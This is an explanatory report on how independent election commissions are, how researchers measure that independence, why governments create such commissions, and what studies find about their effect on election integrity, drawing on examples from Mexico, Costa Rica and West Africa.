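# Independence of Electoral Management Bodies and Its Effect on Election Integrity

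## What does an election commission do, and what makes it independent?

An electoral management body (EMB) is the institution or institutions legally responsible for running or supervising a country's elections. Most people know it as the election commission, though in some countries a court, a ministry or local authorities do the job. Over the past few generations, many countries have moved this work from ministries to commissions that ministers are not supposed to direct. Researchers disagree about how much this has improved elections, and some governments are content with a commission that is independent only in name.

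The case for an independent commission rests on a conflict of interest, since the politicians who control the state also compete in the elections it runs. A minister who oversees the voter roll, hires the people who count the ballots and announces the winner has a personal stake in all three. The first countries to hold democratic elections gave this little thought and left the work to a national ministry. Joseph (2021), in *Independence in Electoral Management*, a primer for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, dates the move to independent bodies to the twentieth century, when decolonisation in Africa and Asia, and later the transitions in Latin America and Eastern Europe, produced many new democracies. Civil society and the courts were young in these countries, so reformers gave elections to bodies separate from both the executive and the legislature.

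### The work of running an election

Catt, Ellis and colleagues (2014), in *Electoral Management Design*, International IDEA's handbook on the subject, treat five tasks as essential:

- deciding who may vote;
- receiving and checking the nominations of parties and candidates;
- conducting the polling;
- counting the votes;
- tabulating them, which means adding up the counts from the polling stations.

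An institution that manages any of the five tasks is an EMB, so a country that divides them among several institutions has several EMBs. A commission that only draws district boundaries is not an EMB, nor is a court that only hears election disputes. The Federal Election Commission in the United States is not one either, because it enforces campaign finance law but does not run elections.

Many commissions do much more than the minimum. *When to Engage with an Electoral Management Body* (2025), a Westminster Foundation for Democracy guide for diplomats and aid organisations, lists duties that include registering voters, drawing boundaries, policing party finances and managing parties' access to the media. These extra duties matter for independence because a governing party has more to gain from controlling a commission that also draws boundaries or registers voters, both of which can tilt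 a result before anyone votes.

It also matters who makes the rules, who applies them and who judges disputes about them. Legislatures pass the election law, but commissions outside the government often write the detailed regulations under it, while ministries that run elections generally only carry out the rules. Peru divides the remaining work among three constitutional bodies: one organises the vote, another administers electoral justice, and the third keeps the civil registry and the electoral roll. In Indonesia the General Elections Commission runs the election, and a separate body supervises the commission and, since 2017, has adjudicated disputes against it. Costa Rica and Brazil, after a history of presidents undermining elections, instead had the same institution run the vote and settle disputes, and filled it mainly with judges. This keeps the executive out, but a party with a complaint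 about the count must take it to the institution responsible for the counting.

### Three models and how common they are

Under the independent model, a body outside the executive runs elections and manages its own budget. An early example is India's Election Commission, established in the 1949 constitution, which Joseph counts as the first EMB to appear in a post-colonial independence constitution. Such a commission is independent of the executive but still accountable, usually to the legislature, the courts or the head of state. In a presidential system the head of state also leads the executive, so a commission can meet the legal definition of independence and still report to a politician with a major stake in the election.

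Under the governmental model, a ministry, the local authorities or both run the election. There are normally no commissioners, only civil servants, and the money comes from the ministry's or municipality's budget. In Sweden, for example, local authorities conduct the voting, and a central Election Authority coordinates the printing of ballot papers, the distribution of seats and the announcement of results.

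In the mixed model, a body outside the executive sets policy or supervises, and a government department does the practical work. In the Netherlands, as Joseph described the system in 2021, the Electoral Council registers parties and candidates, determines the final results and advises the government and parliament on electoral law. The Ministry of the Interior and the municipalities produce the voting materials and organise the voting. Although the council is the independent part of the system, the ministry appoints its seven members through an open recruitment procedure.

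The latest full count by model is a survey of 217 countries and territories that Catt and colleagues published in 2014. In that survey, 63 percent used the independent model, 23 percent the governmental and 12 percent the mixed; the rest held no national elections. The figures are old, but countries rarely change models. Joseph found only 17 changes worldwide between 2006 and 2021, and all the recent ones were towards the independent model. Even if all 17 had come after the survey, the independent share would have risen by only about eight percentage points.

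Classifying countries is a bigger source of error. The United Kingdom has an Electoral Commission that regulates party and campaign finance, while local authorities run the polling. Joseph classifies this as a mixed arrangement, but the 2014 handbook lists the country as governmental for elections, though not for referendums.

*Rise of Electoral Management Bodies* reports that independent bodies are most common in democratising regions, including Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, but that bodies with real autonomy exist mostly in democracies. Counting how many countries use each model therefore does not show how many commissions are free of government pressure.

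### What international norms require

International standards generally call for an independent election authority, but on Joseph's reading Sweden's arrangement does not breach them. The standard with the widest reach is General Comment 25 of 1996, the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the right to vote under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Paragraph 20 calls for an "independent electoral authority" to supervise elections and keep them fair, impartial and lawful. Joseph takes this to mean that states must organise elections independently of the government, but need not set up a structurally separate commission.

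In its *Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters* (2002), the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recommends that every country put an impartial body in charge of applying electoral law. It recommends independent commissions, from the national level down to the polling station, only where administrators have no "longstanding tradition" of independence from those in power. A country whose civil servants have run trusted elections for generations can therefore let them continue. But the code sets no minimum length for this tradition, so a government that wants to keep elections inside its own ministry can claim to have one.

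In article 17 of the African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance (2007), African states undertook to "establish and strengthen independent and impartial national electoral bodies". However, Joseph describes international standards in this field as voluntary commitments that, in most settings, nobody can compel a government to honour.

### Independence in law and in practice

The Venice code's exception makes sense only if a commission can be independent without a law that makes it so. For this reason, formal (*de jure*) independence, which is written into law, is usually distinguished from actual (*de facto*) autonomy, which is a commission's freedom from government pressure in practice.

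Sweden's election administration has little formal independence but a great deal of independence in practice. The ACE Project, an online library on election administration, titles its Swedish case study "Governmental in Form, Independent in Practice". The opposite is also possible, as in a hypothetical example that draws on Joseph. Suppose the law gives each party in parliament one seat on the commission. A ruling party could then sponsor a few small parties that vote its way, and their seats would give the government a majority on the commission without anyone breaking the law.

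*Understanding and Assessing Electoral Commission Independence* (Cheeseman and Elklit, 2020) points out that most commissions in sub-Saharan Africa have "independent" in their names, which guarantees very little. Commissions can come under pressure in ways that the law does not show. Political leaders may ignore a commission's decisions or threaten its members. Staff in the secretariat (the permanent office under the commissioners) or soldiers lent to help with the election may quietly take over decisions that the law reserves for the commissioners.

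On the formal side, the protections that Cheeseman and Elklit look for are fairly concrete:

- a strong legal foundation;
- an appointment procedure that produces credible people and not "stooges";
- security of tenure, so that commissioners can make unpopular decisions and keep their jobs;
- control over staffing, spending and the purchase of things like ballot papers;
- the right to announce the result without waiting for another institution to approve it.

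An independent commission can still be unfair. Impartiality means treating all contestants alike, and it is a separate quality from independence, though people often use the words interchangeably. A commission full of opposition sympathisers may be independent of the government and still rule unfairly against the governing party. Cheeseman and Elklit accept that either side may interfere, but add that the accusation is usually made against the ruling party, which has more power and money to do so. Choosing commissioners who are both independent and impartial is a separate problem, whether the method is to pick non-partisan experts or to balance party nominees against each other.

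Independence is different from capacity, which is the staff, money and skill to run an election well. An independent commission may have complete control of its budget and still be unable to protect the vote because the budget is too small to pay for guarding the ballot boxes. Conversely, at least in principle, a well-funded commission that takes orders from the ruling party can run an election that is orderly and punctual but unfair. Outsiders have trouble telling the two failures apart. When a polling station opens late or a contract for voting equipment looks odd, a suspicious opposition will see manipulation in what may have been disorganisation.

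### Measuring autonomy and integrity

Formal independence is easier to measure than actual autonomy because researchers can read the law. Actual autonomy requires judgement, and most comparative research relies on Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a dataset of country experts' ratings that reaches back to 1789. V-Dem asks its experts whether the electoral management body has "autonomy from government to apply election laws and administrative rules impartially" in national elections and, separately, whether it has enough staff and resources to administer a well-run election. Experts answer both questions on a scale from 0 to 4.

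| Score | Autonomy | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The government, the military or another ruling group controls the EMB | Glaring shortages of staff, money or other resources |
| 1 | Some freedom, but the EMB favours the rulers on matters that can sway the outcome | Smaller shortages that still do serious damage in many parts of the country |
| 2 | Some freedom and some bias, with an unclear effect on the outcome | Possibly serious problems, which may come from error or bad luck |
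| 3 | Free and impartial almost always; any influence is too minor to affect outcomes | Some shortages, neither serious nor widespread |
| 4 | Free, and impartial in applying the rules | Enough staff and resources |

V-Dem aims to have at least five experts rate each country in each year. A statistical model converts their answers into a continuous score, adjusting for differences in how reliable the raters are and how they use the scale, since one may give a 2 where another would give a 3. The question covers any body that administers elections, including ministries, so a governmental system like Sweden's can in principle receive a 4.

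The question's wording combines autonomy with impartiality, and the scale has no rating for a commission that is free of the government but biased against it. Studies that use this score as a measure of independence are therefore measuring a mix of the two. The experts also know how each election turned out, so someone who watched a government steal an election will probably give the commission a lower score too, whatever the commissioners did.

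V-Dem also includes its autonomy and capacity ratings among the eight components of its Clean Elections Index, alongside ratings of things like vote buying, intimidation and the accuracy of the voter register. If a researcher finds that autonomous commissions go with high scores on that index, this is partly because the index includes the autonomy rating. The overlap is far from total, since about 48 percent of the variation in the autonomy ratings in V-Dem's version 16 is not shared with the rest of the index. But a careful study has to take the autonomy and capacity ratings out of the index first, or use another measure of election integrity, meaning how far an election meets accepted standards before, during and after polling day.

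The main alternative is the Perceptions of Electoral Integrity survey. *Electoral Integrity Global Report 2025* (Garnett, James and Caal-Lam, 2025) presents its latest release, which covers 643 national elections in 170 countries from mid-2012 to the end of 2024. About a month after the polls close, the project sends a questionnaire to some forty academic experts on the country. The questions cover eleven stages of the election, from the drafting of electoral laws to the results and the conduct of the electoral authorities. The project uses the answers to calculate a score between 0 and 100 based on four principles: fair competition between parties (contestation), wide and even turnout (participation), informed debate (deliberation), and lawful conduct with working channels for complaints (adjudication).

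On this index, the most recent elections in Sweden, Canada and the Netherlands score 89, 86 and 81, so each of the three models has produced at least one highly rated election. India, which has a constitutional commission, scores 52. Gaps that wide probably reflect real differences, but small ones are weak evidence because few experts rated each election. Only 10 percent of the experts replied in 2024, giving 375 responses for 57 elections, an average of between six and seven each.

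The survey has a circularity similar to V-Dem's. One of its questions is whether the election authorities were impartial, and the answer counts towards the project's additive indices, which combine the individual questions directly. Garnett and colleagues leave that question out of the newer index based on the four principles, though they keep one on whether the authorities allowed public scrutiny of their performance. The newer index is therefore safer for testing whether independent commissions produce better elections.

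## Why would a government create a commission it does not control, and why obey it?

A government that hands elections to an independent commission gives up control of the process that can remove it from office. And since the commission has no soldiers, a government that dislikes the result could ignore it. Most work on this puzzle focuses on what the losing side might do after the vote. Political scientists have used game theory to list each side's options and payoffs and work out what each would do if it expected the others to act in their own interests.

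### When a ruling party ties its own hands

Magaloni (2010), in *The Game of Electoral Fraud and the Ousting of Authoritarian Rule*, models an election in an autocracy that lets opposition parties compete. The players are a ruling party and two opposition parties, B and C. They move in order once people have voted:

1. The ruling party either counts honestly or commits fraud.
2. Party B sees this and either accepts the result or protests.
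3. Party C sees both moves and faces the same choice as B.

Fraud brings the ruling party extra seats, but the party must spend resources enforcing the false result, and it loses moderate supporters who dislike cheating. An opposition party that accepts a stolen election may get seats or cabinet posts as a reward, but it loses its "radicals", the voters who most dislike the regime. If both opposition parties protest together, open conflict follows, and the opposition can win only if the army abandons the government.

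Suppose first that everyone can see whether fraud took place. An opposition party goes along with it when

U + S − L > W

where U is the party's payoff from a clean and accepted election, S is the change in seats and posts that the fraud and any bribe bring it, L is the support it will later lose for going along, and W is its expected payoff from open conflict. If this holds for even one of the two parties, and fraud pays for the ruling party, the ruling party cheats and gets away with it. If it holds for neither, cheating means a revolt, and a ruling party that fears the revolt more than defeat will count honestly. Magaloni explains the peaceful defeats of the ruling parties in Senegal in 2000 and Kenya in 2002 in this way, because in both countries the opposition had united behind one candidate.

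So far the ruling party has no reason to create a commission, because either it can get away with fraud and wants to keep control of the count, or the threat of revolt deters it and it already counts honestly. It has a reason only when voters cannot tell whether there was fraud and must rely on what the parties say. Magaloni assumes that radicals will not believe a result unless both opposition parties accept it, and that moderates will not believe an accusation of fraud unless both parties make it. An opposition party that alleges fraud after a clean election therefore wins over the other party's radicals but loses its own moderates. If the two parties' radicals together outnumber their moderates, at least one party gains by protesting, so even an honest winner faces a disputed victory.

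The opposition has no reason to believe the ruling party's promise to count honestly. In this version of the model, which leaves out the cost of enforcing a fraud, the ruling party does at least as well by cheating as by counting honestly, whatever the opposition does. The ruling party can instead make itself unable to cheat by letting a body it does not control run the election. Magaloni argues that this works only if the government and the opposition have equal representation on the board, the commission has real power over the process, and the public respects it.

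A ruling party will create a commission it does not control only if it expects to win a clean election and the opposition could threaten damaging protests even after one. Higashijima's *The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box* is compatible with the first condition. It argues that dictators who can win support by distributing economic benefits have less need of blatant fraud, which would spoil much of what they hope to gain from holding an election.

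The second condition has less support in the model than it seems to. In Magaloni's game, if only one opposition party protests a clean victory, the ruling party comes out slightly ahead because moderate voters desert the protester. The damage that would make a ruling party give up control, such as violence or investors pulling out, comes from the case of Mexico and is not included in the game's payoffs.

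### How Mexico got its Federal Electoral Institute

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had governed Mexico for decades by 1988, when, according to Magaloni, it committed massive fraud against the left-wing presidential candidate Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas. On election night, Cárdenas and the candidate of the conservative National Action Party (PAN) signed a joint call to annul the vote, but the PAN soon backed out. Army units were waiting in basements in central Mexico City, according to the memoirs of the president at the time. The official results also left the PRI short of the supermajority it needed to amend the constitution, so the PAN could trade its votes for concessions. It obtained electoral reforms in 1991 and 1993. Most PAN voters stayed loyal because they disliked the left more than the deal.

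In early 1994 the Zapatistas, a guerrilla movement in the south, rose against the government, and in March an assassin killed the PRI's presidential candidate, Luis Donaldo Colosio. Investors were moving out of peso bonds into bonds tied to the dollar. President Carlos Salinas feared that Cárdenas's party, by then called the PRD, would reject the coming election and take its supporters into the streets during an armed rebellion. He negotiated a reform with both opposition parties under which the PRI gave up control of the board of the Federal Electoral Institute, created in 1990, and the institute received the powers and money to run the election. The PRI had a large lead in the polls, so Salinas could expect his party to keep the presidency without cheating. The PRI could not easily reverse the concession afterwards, because it still lacked the votes to amend the constitution alone.

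The PRI won in 1994, lost the presidency in 2000 and left office peacefully. This fits Magaloni's argument well, but she developed it partly from this case, so the fit is only weak evidence for it. The institute of 1994 was also less independent than her theory requires, because the interior minister chaired its board until another reform in 1996.

Costa Rica had reached an independent electoral body almost half a century earlier by a more violent route. Under the older constitutional design, the executive ran elections and the legislature approved the results, in the hope that each would check the other. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq has pointed out that this fails when one party controls both. In 1948 Costa Rica's electoral tribunal declared the opposition candidate, Otilio Ulate, the winner of the presidential election. Congress, where the government's supporters had a majority,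 annulled the vote, and a short civil war followed. The constitution of 1949 then gave an electoral tribunal exclusive authority over elections. The government's opponents wrote the new rules after winning the war, so this was not a case of a ruling party choosing to limit its own power.

### Why a loser might accept the commission's word

Salinas could allow an honest count because he expected his party to win easily. In a close race, the loser has to accept a narrow defeat, possibly on the word of officials who cannot enforce the result. *Third-party actors and the success of democracy* (Chernykh and Svolik, 2015) considers election commissions, courts and observers together and finds that these third parties help most in close elections. The prospect of a confrontation is usually enough to make the loser comply when the margin is wide, but when it is narrow, both sides may think they would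 win a fight.

A small example with invented numbers shows how a commission's report can change the outcome even if the commission cannot enforce it. The official count gives the incumbent a narrow victory, but local officials may have padded it. Neither side knows who really won, and both put the odds at even. The commission investigates and names a winner, and then the other side either accepts this or fights. The payoffs are as follows.

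- Holding office is worth 100 points.
- Accepting defeat is worth 20, for the seats in parliament and the chance to run again.
- A fight costs each side 20, and the side that loses it gets nothing else.
- If the challenger really won the election, it wins a fight 80 percent of the time, because more people turn out for it and soldiers hesitate to shoot.
- If the incumbent really won, the challenger wins a fight only 10 percent of the time.

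Without a commission, the challenger estimates its chance of winning a fight at 45 percent, halfway between 80 and 10. Fighting is worth 45 − 20 = 25 points and accepting is worth 20, so it fights. The incumbent makes the same calculation with a 55 percent chance, expects 35 points from fighting, and refuses to leave. Both act sensibly, but together they get 60 points, when a peaceful outcome would have given them 120.

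Now suppose a commission that is right 80 percent of the time investigates. If it confirms the incumbent's victory, the challenger's estimate of the chance that it was robbed falls from 50 to 20 percent. Its chance of winning a fight drops to 24 percent and fighting is worth only 4 points, so the challenger accepts defeat. If the commission names the challenger as the winner, the incumbent's chance of surviving a fight falls to 34 percent. Fighting is then worth 14 points, less than the 20 the incumbent gets by stepping down, so it steps down.

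*Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (2013) adds a reason the announcement must be public. After an election that people trust, each citizen knows roughly how popular the incumbent is and knows that everyone else knows it too. People who would protest only in a large crowd can then judge whether enough others will join them.

After a landslide, the report would have made no difference. If the challenger had seen only a 10 percent chance that the election was stolen, fighting would have been worth −3 points, and the challenger would have conceded without a report.

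Chernykh and Svolik find that a third party need not be impartial to matter, and that the kind both sides will accept is moderately biased towards the incumbent. Using the same numbers, we can consider a commission that declares the incumbent the winner whenever it really won, and also in 40 percent of the cases where it really lost. When this commission announces an incumbent victory, the challenger sees a 29 percent chance that the incumbent really lost. Fighting is worth 10 points, so the challenger still accepts the result.

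| Invented example | Incumbent's expected points | Challenger's expected points |
|---|---|---|
| No commission, both sides fight | 35 | 25 |
| Impartial commission, right 80 percent of the time | 60 | 60 |
| Commission with a moderate bias to the incumbent | 76 | 44 |

The challenger would prefer the impartial commission but is still better off with the biased one than in a fight. An incumbent with somewhat better odds in a fight might reject the impartial commission but accept the biased one. The bias has a limit, because the challenger learns little from a commission that nearly always sides with the incumbent. In this example, the commission could hide up to three-quarters of the challenger's real victories before the challenger would prefer to fight. A result that both sides accept can therefore still be wrong, and a study that measures integrity by the absence of post-election disputes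 would count it as a success.

The two models disagree about how independent the commission must be. In Magaloni's, the opposition will not trust a commission unless it is independent, while in Chernykh and Svolik's it may lean towards the government. Mexico's 1994 board, which a minister chaired, looks closer to the commission in Chernykh and Svolik's model. The models also differ on which governments agree to a commission. In Chernykh and Svolik's, incumbents adopt one when they fear that a narrow victory will lead to a damaging confrontation, whereas in Magaloni's the ruling party expects to win comfortably.

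### Does protest really punish fraud?

Both models explain little if governments have little to fear from the losers. *The Risk of Protest Won't Stop Election Manipulation* (Harvey, 2023) examined 647 elections in non-democracies between 1990 and 2012 and found that protests followed only 143 of them, or 22 percent. A third of those 143 elections had a single protest event. The severity of the manipulation was unrelated to the number of post-election protests.

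Harvey's explanation is that fraud can be a sign of strength. Large-scale rigging takes money, organisation and a united elite, all of which a government can also use against protesters. Harvey and Mukherjee (2018), in *Methods of Election Manipulation and the Likelihood of Post-Election Protest*, found that manipulation that mobilises voters, such as vote-buying, is associated with a lower risk of protest. In Belarus, for example, hundreds of thousands of people protested in 2020 after President Lukashenka claimed more than 80 percent of the vote, but he had claimed about as much or more in 2006, 2010 and 2015 without setting off protests on that scale. Harvey attributes the difference to a stagnant economy, the government's handling of the pandemic and an opposition united around one candidate.

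Counting protests cannot fully settle whether the threat of protest deters fraud. A government that really fears protest will count honestly or create a commission, and its elections will then appear in the data as elections without protest. Magaloni's model also predicts plenty of fraud without much unrest, because the ruling party needs to buy off only one opposition party. But Harvey's figures still weaken the general claim, because many governments rigged elections heavily and met no protest. It is hard to see why those governments would have given up control of the count out of fear.

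Harvey did find one exception, which is that protest is more likely to begin when heavy fraud comes with a small margin of victory. Chernykh and Svolik also expect a commission to matter when the margin is small, so the models probably describe a minority of cases, but an important one. However, a close race also works against the commission. *Can Courts in Nondemocracies Deter Election Fraud?* reports earlier research by Popova on judges, which found that strong competition led ruling parties to interfere in election cases to get the outcome they needed. A government about to lose narrowly has the same motive to pressure election commissioners.

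The evidence supports the assumption that losers calculate better than it supports the assumption that fraud causes street protests. In *When Will Parties Comply with Electoral Results?* (2011), Chernykh studied how parties in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union responded to elections between 1990 and 2009. Parties considered their chances of winning future elections as well as the election they had just lost. She points out that losers dispute some clean elections and accept some fraudulent ones. Since 1988, Mexico's PRD alone has responded in ways ranging from compliance to street protests.

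Neither model explains much about established democracies. Canada created its election agency in 1920 and Australia its commission in 1984, and neither government was trying to prevent a revolt. A simpler motive may be enough in such countries, because a party that expects to spend some years in opposition benefits from rules that will bind its rivals when they govern.

### How independent commissions spread

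Fear of protest also cannot easily explain why so many countries adopted the same institution within a few decades. *The Rise of Electoral Management Bodies* (Langford, Schiel and Wilson, 2021) counts 11 constitutions in 1950 and 75 in 2013 that provided for independent electoral oversight by a commission, a court or both. Part of the increase is due to decolonisation, which multiplied the number of countries writing constitutions. Adoption sped up in the late 1970s, at the start of what political scientists call the third wave of democratisation. Latin America accounts for much of the growth in the 1970s and sub-Saharan Africa for much of it in the 1990s.

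Ordinary laws have moved in the same direction. The last country Joseph records as returning from an independent body to a governmental one is the Czech Republic, in 1995. Langford and colleagues found that the number of democracies with independent bodies rose from 70 to 90 between 2006 and 2019. Among non-democracies, it rose from 43 to 49 by 2014 and then fell to 40. Joseph found no recent moves away from the independent model, so the fall more likely comes from changes in which countries count as democracies than from governments closing their commissions.

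Langford and colleagues found that independent commissions spread without a comparable increase in the average autonomy of election bodies, as rated by V-Dem's experts. The correlation between a country's formal model and its autonomy rating was only 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The legal model alone is therefore a very poor guide to how free a commission is. Legal independence may still help a country that adopts it, because places like Sweden, with a governmental model and trusted civil servants, lower the correlation, as do autocracies with commissions that are independent only on paper.

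### Why many new commissions were hollow

Gazibo (2006), in *The Forging of Institutional Autonomy*, studies seven West and Central African countries and looks for the difference between their commissions in how each was founded. He argues that by the 1990s a democratic reputation was valuable enough abroad that even repressive governments would grant a commission formal powers they had no intention of respecting. To tell such commissions from real ones, he sorts founding processes into five types, based on whether one side decided alone or both sides negotiated, and which side was stronger.

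| Founding process | Who decides | Commission to expect | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed | The opposition | Free of the government, but the opposition may control it | Benin, 1995 |
| Outsider-led negotiation | Both sides, with the opposition stronger | Also free, but a government that recovers may try to reverse it | Benin and Niger in later reforms |
| Consensual | Both sides | Autonomous, unless the parties push out members from civil society | Ghana from 2000, Benin from 2001, Niger from 2004 |
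| Government-led negotiation | Both sides, with the government stronger | Weak, with room to grow if the government weakens | Senegal, Cameroon, Ghana at first |
| Managed | The government | Subordinate to the government | Togo, Burkina Faso |

In Benin, parliament created the electoral commission in 1995 against the will of President Nicéphore Soglo. The opposition held a majority in parliament and had come to doubt that he would hold fair elections. The government objected that such reforms were its own responsibility, but the Constitutional Court sided with parliament. Cameroon's government responded to demands for an independent commission in 2000 by creating a body with 17 listed powers, including work on the voter roll. The president chose all its members, and it had no financial autonomy. Five opposition parties boycotted its creation.

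Togo's electoral commission collapsed two days after the 1998 presidential election, when its chair and four members representing the government resigned. The minister in charge of territorial administration took over the count, and President Gnassingbé Eyadéma emerged as the winner with 52 percent.

Niger is a rare test of what happens when a ruler wrongly expects to win. General Ibrahim Baré took power in a coup in January 1996 and let a commission run the presidential election that July because he was confident of winning, which is Magaloni's first condition. When the results went badly against him, the junta dissolved the commission. His confidence was enough to get the commission created, but the commission had no protection from him because he still controlled the army. The PRI in Mexico had also expected to win, but it had given up the votes it needed to reverse the reform.

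After two years of opposition pressure, Niger's junta agreed to a new independent commission in 1998, and by 2004 a consensual agreement covered the rules. Gazibo calls this a lock-in effect, in which parties and civic groups come to depend on an institution and defend it, making it harder to abolish over time. A shift in the balance of power can also improve a commission that began badly. Burkina Faso's first commission, in 1996, worked under a ministry. After the killing of the journalist Norbert Zongo in 1998, mass protests threatened to bring down President Blaise Compaoré, and in 2000 parliament gave the commission control of the whole process, including the voter roll. Compaoré did not interfere with the commission at the next presidential election, in 2005, but he secretly gave money to some opposition leaders. When the payments became public during the campaign, the opposition parties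 turned on each other, and he won with 80 percent of the vote. Gazibo thinks the commission had made open fraud too risky and pushed Compaoré towards other methods. Compaoré may also have had no need of fraud against eleven weak and divided opponents.

One weakness of the typology is that Gazibo sometimes judges a commission's autonomy by the election result, which makes it unclear whether the commission caused the result. He cites the defeat of Senegal's president in 2000 as proof that the country's election observatory had become autonomous. Magaloni considers the observatory's independence questionable because the president had appointed its head, and she credits the united opposition for his defeat. If she is right, a weak body happened to be in place when the government could no longer risk cheating. The founding process may then matter less in itself than as a sign of who held power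 at the time.

Later reporting supports Gazibo's view that the law alone explains little. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reports that several West African commissions have almost identical legal protections but very different degrees of autonomy. It also reports that Benin's finance ministry has tried to control the commission's spending in advance, so even the best founding process in the sample left the government a way to apply pressure. Lock-in has proved weaker than Gazibo hoped. Soldiers overthrew the governments of Burkina Faso in 2022 and Niger in 2023, and in July 2025 Burkina Faso's military rulers abolished the country's electoral commission and returned elections to the interior ministry.

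## Do countries with independent commissions hold cleaner elections?

On average, countries whose election commissions act independently in practice hold cleaner elections. Countries whose laws make the commission independent show no clear advantage over countries where a ministry or local authorities run the voting. Both findings can be true because a commission's legal status is a poor guide to how independently it acts. It is much harder to show that independence in practice causes cleaner elections.

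### Latin America

The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from Latin America. *Electoral Governance Matters* (Hartlyn, McCoy and Mustillo 2008; Spanish version 2009) studied 104 presidential elections in 19 countries, starting in 1980 or with the election that marked a country's transition to democracy, and ending in April 2003. It classified each election as acceptable, flawed or unacceptable, relying mainly on the reports of domestic and international observers. A flawed election had serious problems that did not change who won the presidency. An unacceptable one had problems so bad that the result did not reflect the voters' choice.

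They also sorted the commissions by membership, as it looked when the members took office:

- one party had enough seats to take most decisions alone, whether or not it did so;
- several parties had seats and none could decide alone;
- some members represented parties and others were independent, as in Uruguay;
- the members were independent professionals who owed their seats to merit.

When neither the sitting president nor the ruling party was running, an otherwise average election had an estimated 48 percent chance of being acceptable if one party controlled the commission. The chance was 85 percent if the commission had a balance of parties and 98 percent if it was made up of independent professionals. These estimates hold constant factors such as income per head, corruption, the margin of victory and how democratic the country had been the year before. Commissions that combined party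 members and independents did no better than one-party commissions, but they made up less than 6 percent of the cases, too few to judge.

These figures are imprecise because the sample is small. Given the uncertainty in the estimated effects alone, the 98 percent could be as low as about 71 percent, and the gain from balancing the parties could be close to zero.

The individual cases also mostly link independent commissions to cleaner elections. Hartlyn and colleagues found only three flawed elections under independent professional commissions. Haiti's commission in 1990 was provisional and short of technical skill, though the parties accepted the result. Venezuela's commission had two months to prepare for the July 2000 election. Peru's 1995 election is more worrying, because President Alberto Fujimori, who had carried out a "self-coup" in 1992, was running for re-election and tried to get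 around the electoral authorities. One-party commissions ran flawed or unacceptable elections in Mexico before 1994, in Haiti in 1995 and 2000, and in Peru in 2000. Nicaragua's 1990 election was an exception, as it succeeded under a one-party commission, with a strong presence of international observers.

Elections were more likely to be flawed when a sitting president ran for re-election, whatever type of commission ran them. When the president ran and won, 71 percent of elections were flawed or unacceptable, compared with 15 percent when the governing party lost power. Acceptable elections also became less likely as the margin of victory grew, although Hartlyn and colleagues had expected close races to cause the most trouble. They suspect that this reflects opposition boycotts, which leave the winner with an enormous lead.

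Hartlyn and colleagues also tested the effect of the law alone, scoring each commission from constitutions and statutes regardless of who sat on it. A commission scored higher if several institutions shared the appointments or if judges or civic groups controlled them, and if its members' terms outlasted those of the politicians who chose them. The appointment part of the score had no statistically significant effect on its own, meaning that chance could easily have produced a link of that size. A higher appointment score was associated with better elections only where corruption was low, and the association weakened as corruption rose. Fujimori politicised Peru's commission even though it had the highest score in the region, 10.

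The benefit in Latin America therefore came from commissions whose members looked free of party control when they took office. This quality is closer to actual autonomy than to formal independence, though people often cite the study to support the independent model.

### Africa

Comparing legal models within Africa is difficult because they vary so little. By 2019, according to Langford and colleagues, all but ten states in sub-Saharan Africa had the independent model, and those ten had the mixed one. Practice varies much more. Campion and Jega (2023) reviewed expert ratings of African commissions and found wide differences in performance and autonomy, but not the overall decline that talk of democratic backsliding might suggest. The Conversation's *The challenges African election bodies face go beyond democratic backsliding* reports that between 2006 and 2022 almost as many African commissions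 lost autonomy as gained it. Many countries' ratings rose and fell several times, and eight fell sharply between 2021 and 2022, possibly because the pandemic gave governments an excuse to restrict rights.

Countries rarely change their legal model, so changes in the model cannot explain most of this movement. The African ratings alone do not show whether elections improved where autonomy rose. That would require comparing them with a separate measure of how clean the elections were.

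### A thousand elections worldwide

Studies that compared countries around the world gave less support to the independent model, and some found no link between it and clean elections, or even a negative one. *Getting away with foul play?* (Birch and Van Ham, 2017) cites several earlier works, including Birch's *Electoral Malpractice* (2011) and Pippa Norris's *Why Elections Fail* (2015), which found that formal independence mattered considerably less than whether officials were impartial in practice.

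Birch and Van Ham's study is the most thorough test of the question. It covers 1,047 national elections in 156 countries between 1990 and 2012. In all of them, the law allowed several parties to compete. They measured integrity on a scale from 0 to 4, with 4 the cleanest, by averaging V-Dem's expert ratings of vote buying, government intimidation, election violence, and other irregularities such as ballot-stuffing. They left out the ratings of the commission and the media so that an autonomous commission would not raise the integrity score by definition. Their scale still has a correlation of 0.86 with V-Dem's overall judgement of each election.

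The study measured formal independence using International IDEA's 2006 classification and compared countries under the independent model with all the rest. In the raw figures, countries with governmental systems had cleaner elections than countries with independent commissions. With controls for income, region, the electoral system and other factors, the estimated effect of the independent model was still negative but not statistically significant. Applying the 2006 classification to elections as early as 1990 must have misclassified some countries, since a country that created its commission in 2004 would count as independent for an election in 1992. But the result was much the same when the study used only elections from 2007 to 2012.

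Actual autonomy made a large difference. For this test, Birch and Van Ham could compare each country with itself at different elections. This method, called fixed effects, removes the influence of anything about a country that stays the same, such as its colonial history. Moving from the lowest to the highest autonomy rating was associated with a rise of about 1.3 points in integrity, roughly a third of the scale. Hardly any country changes that much, though. A one-point improvement in autonomy, such as from "some freedom and some bias" to "free and impartial almost always", would be associated with a rise of about 0.3 points.

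Among commissions with similar autonomy, those with greater capacity also tended to run cleaner elections. The presence of international observers made no significant difference. Experts rated 19 percent of the elections run by clearly biased authorities as free and fair, so autonomy is evidently not essential. Birch and Van Ham attribute some of these successes to courts, media and civil society that made up for a weak commission.

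Their sample shows a gap between law and practice. About two-thirds of the countries had a formally independent commission. In 24 percent of the elections, experts judged that the authorities showed some partiality or were plainly under the government's control, and in another 16 percent the experts could not clearly tell whether the authorities were impartial. Langford and colleagues cite a similar finding from a dataset by Bishop and Hoeffler, which covers five conditions for a fair election, including whether the commission obeys the law and whether someone can review its decisions. Only about 53 percent of the states that reported having an independent commission met all five.

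### Does constitutional status help?

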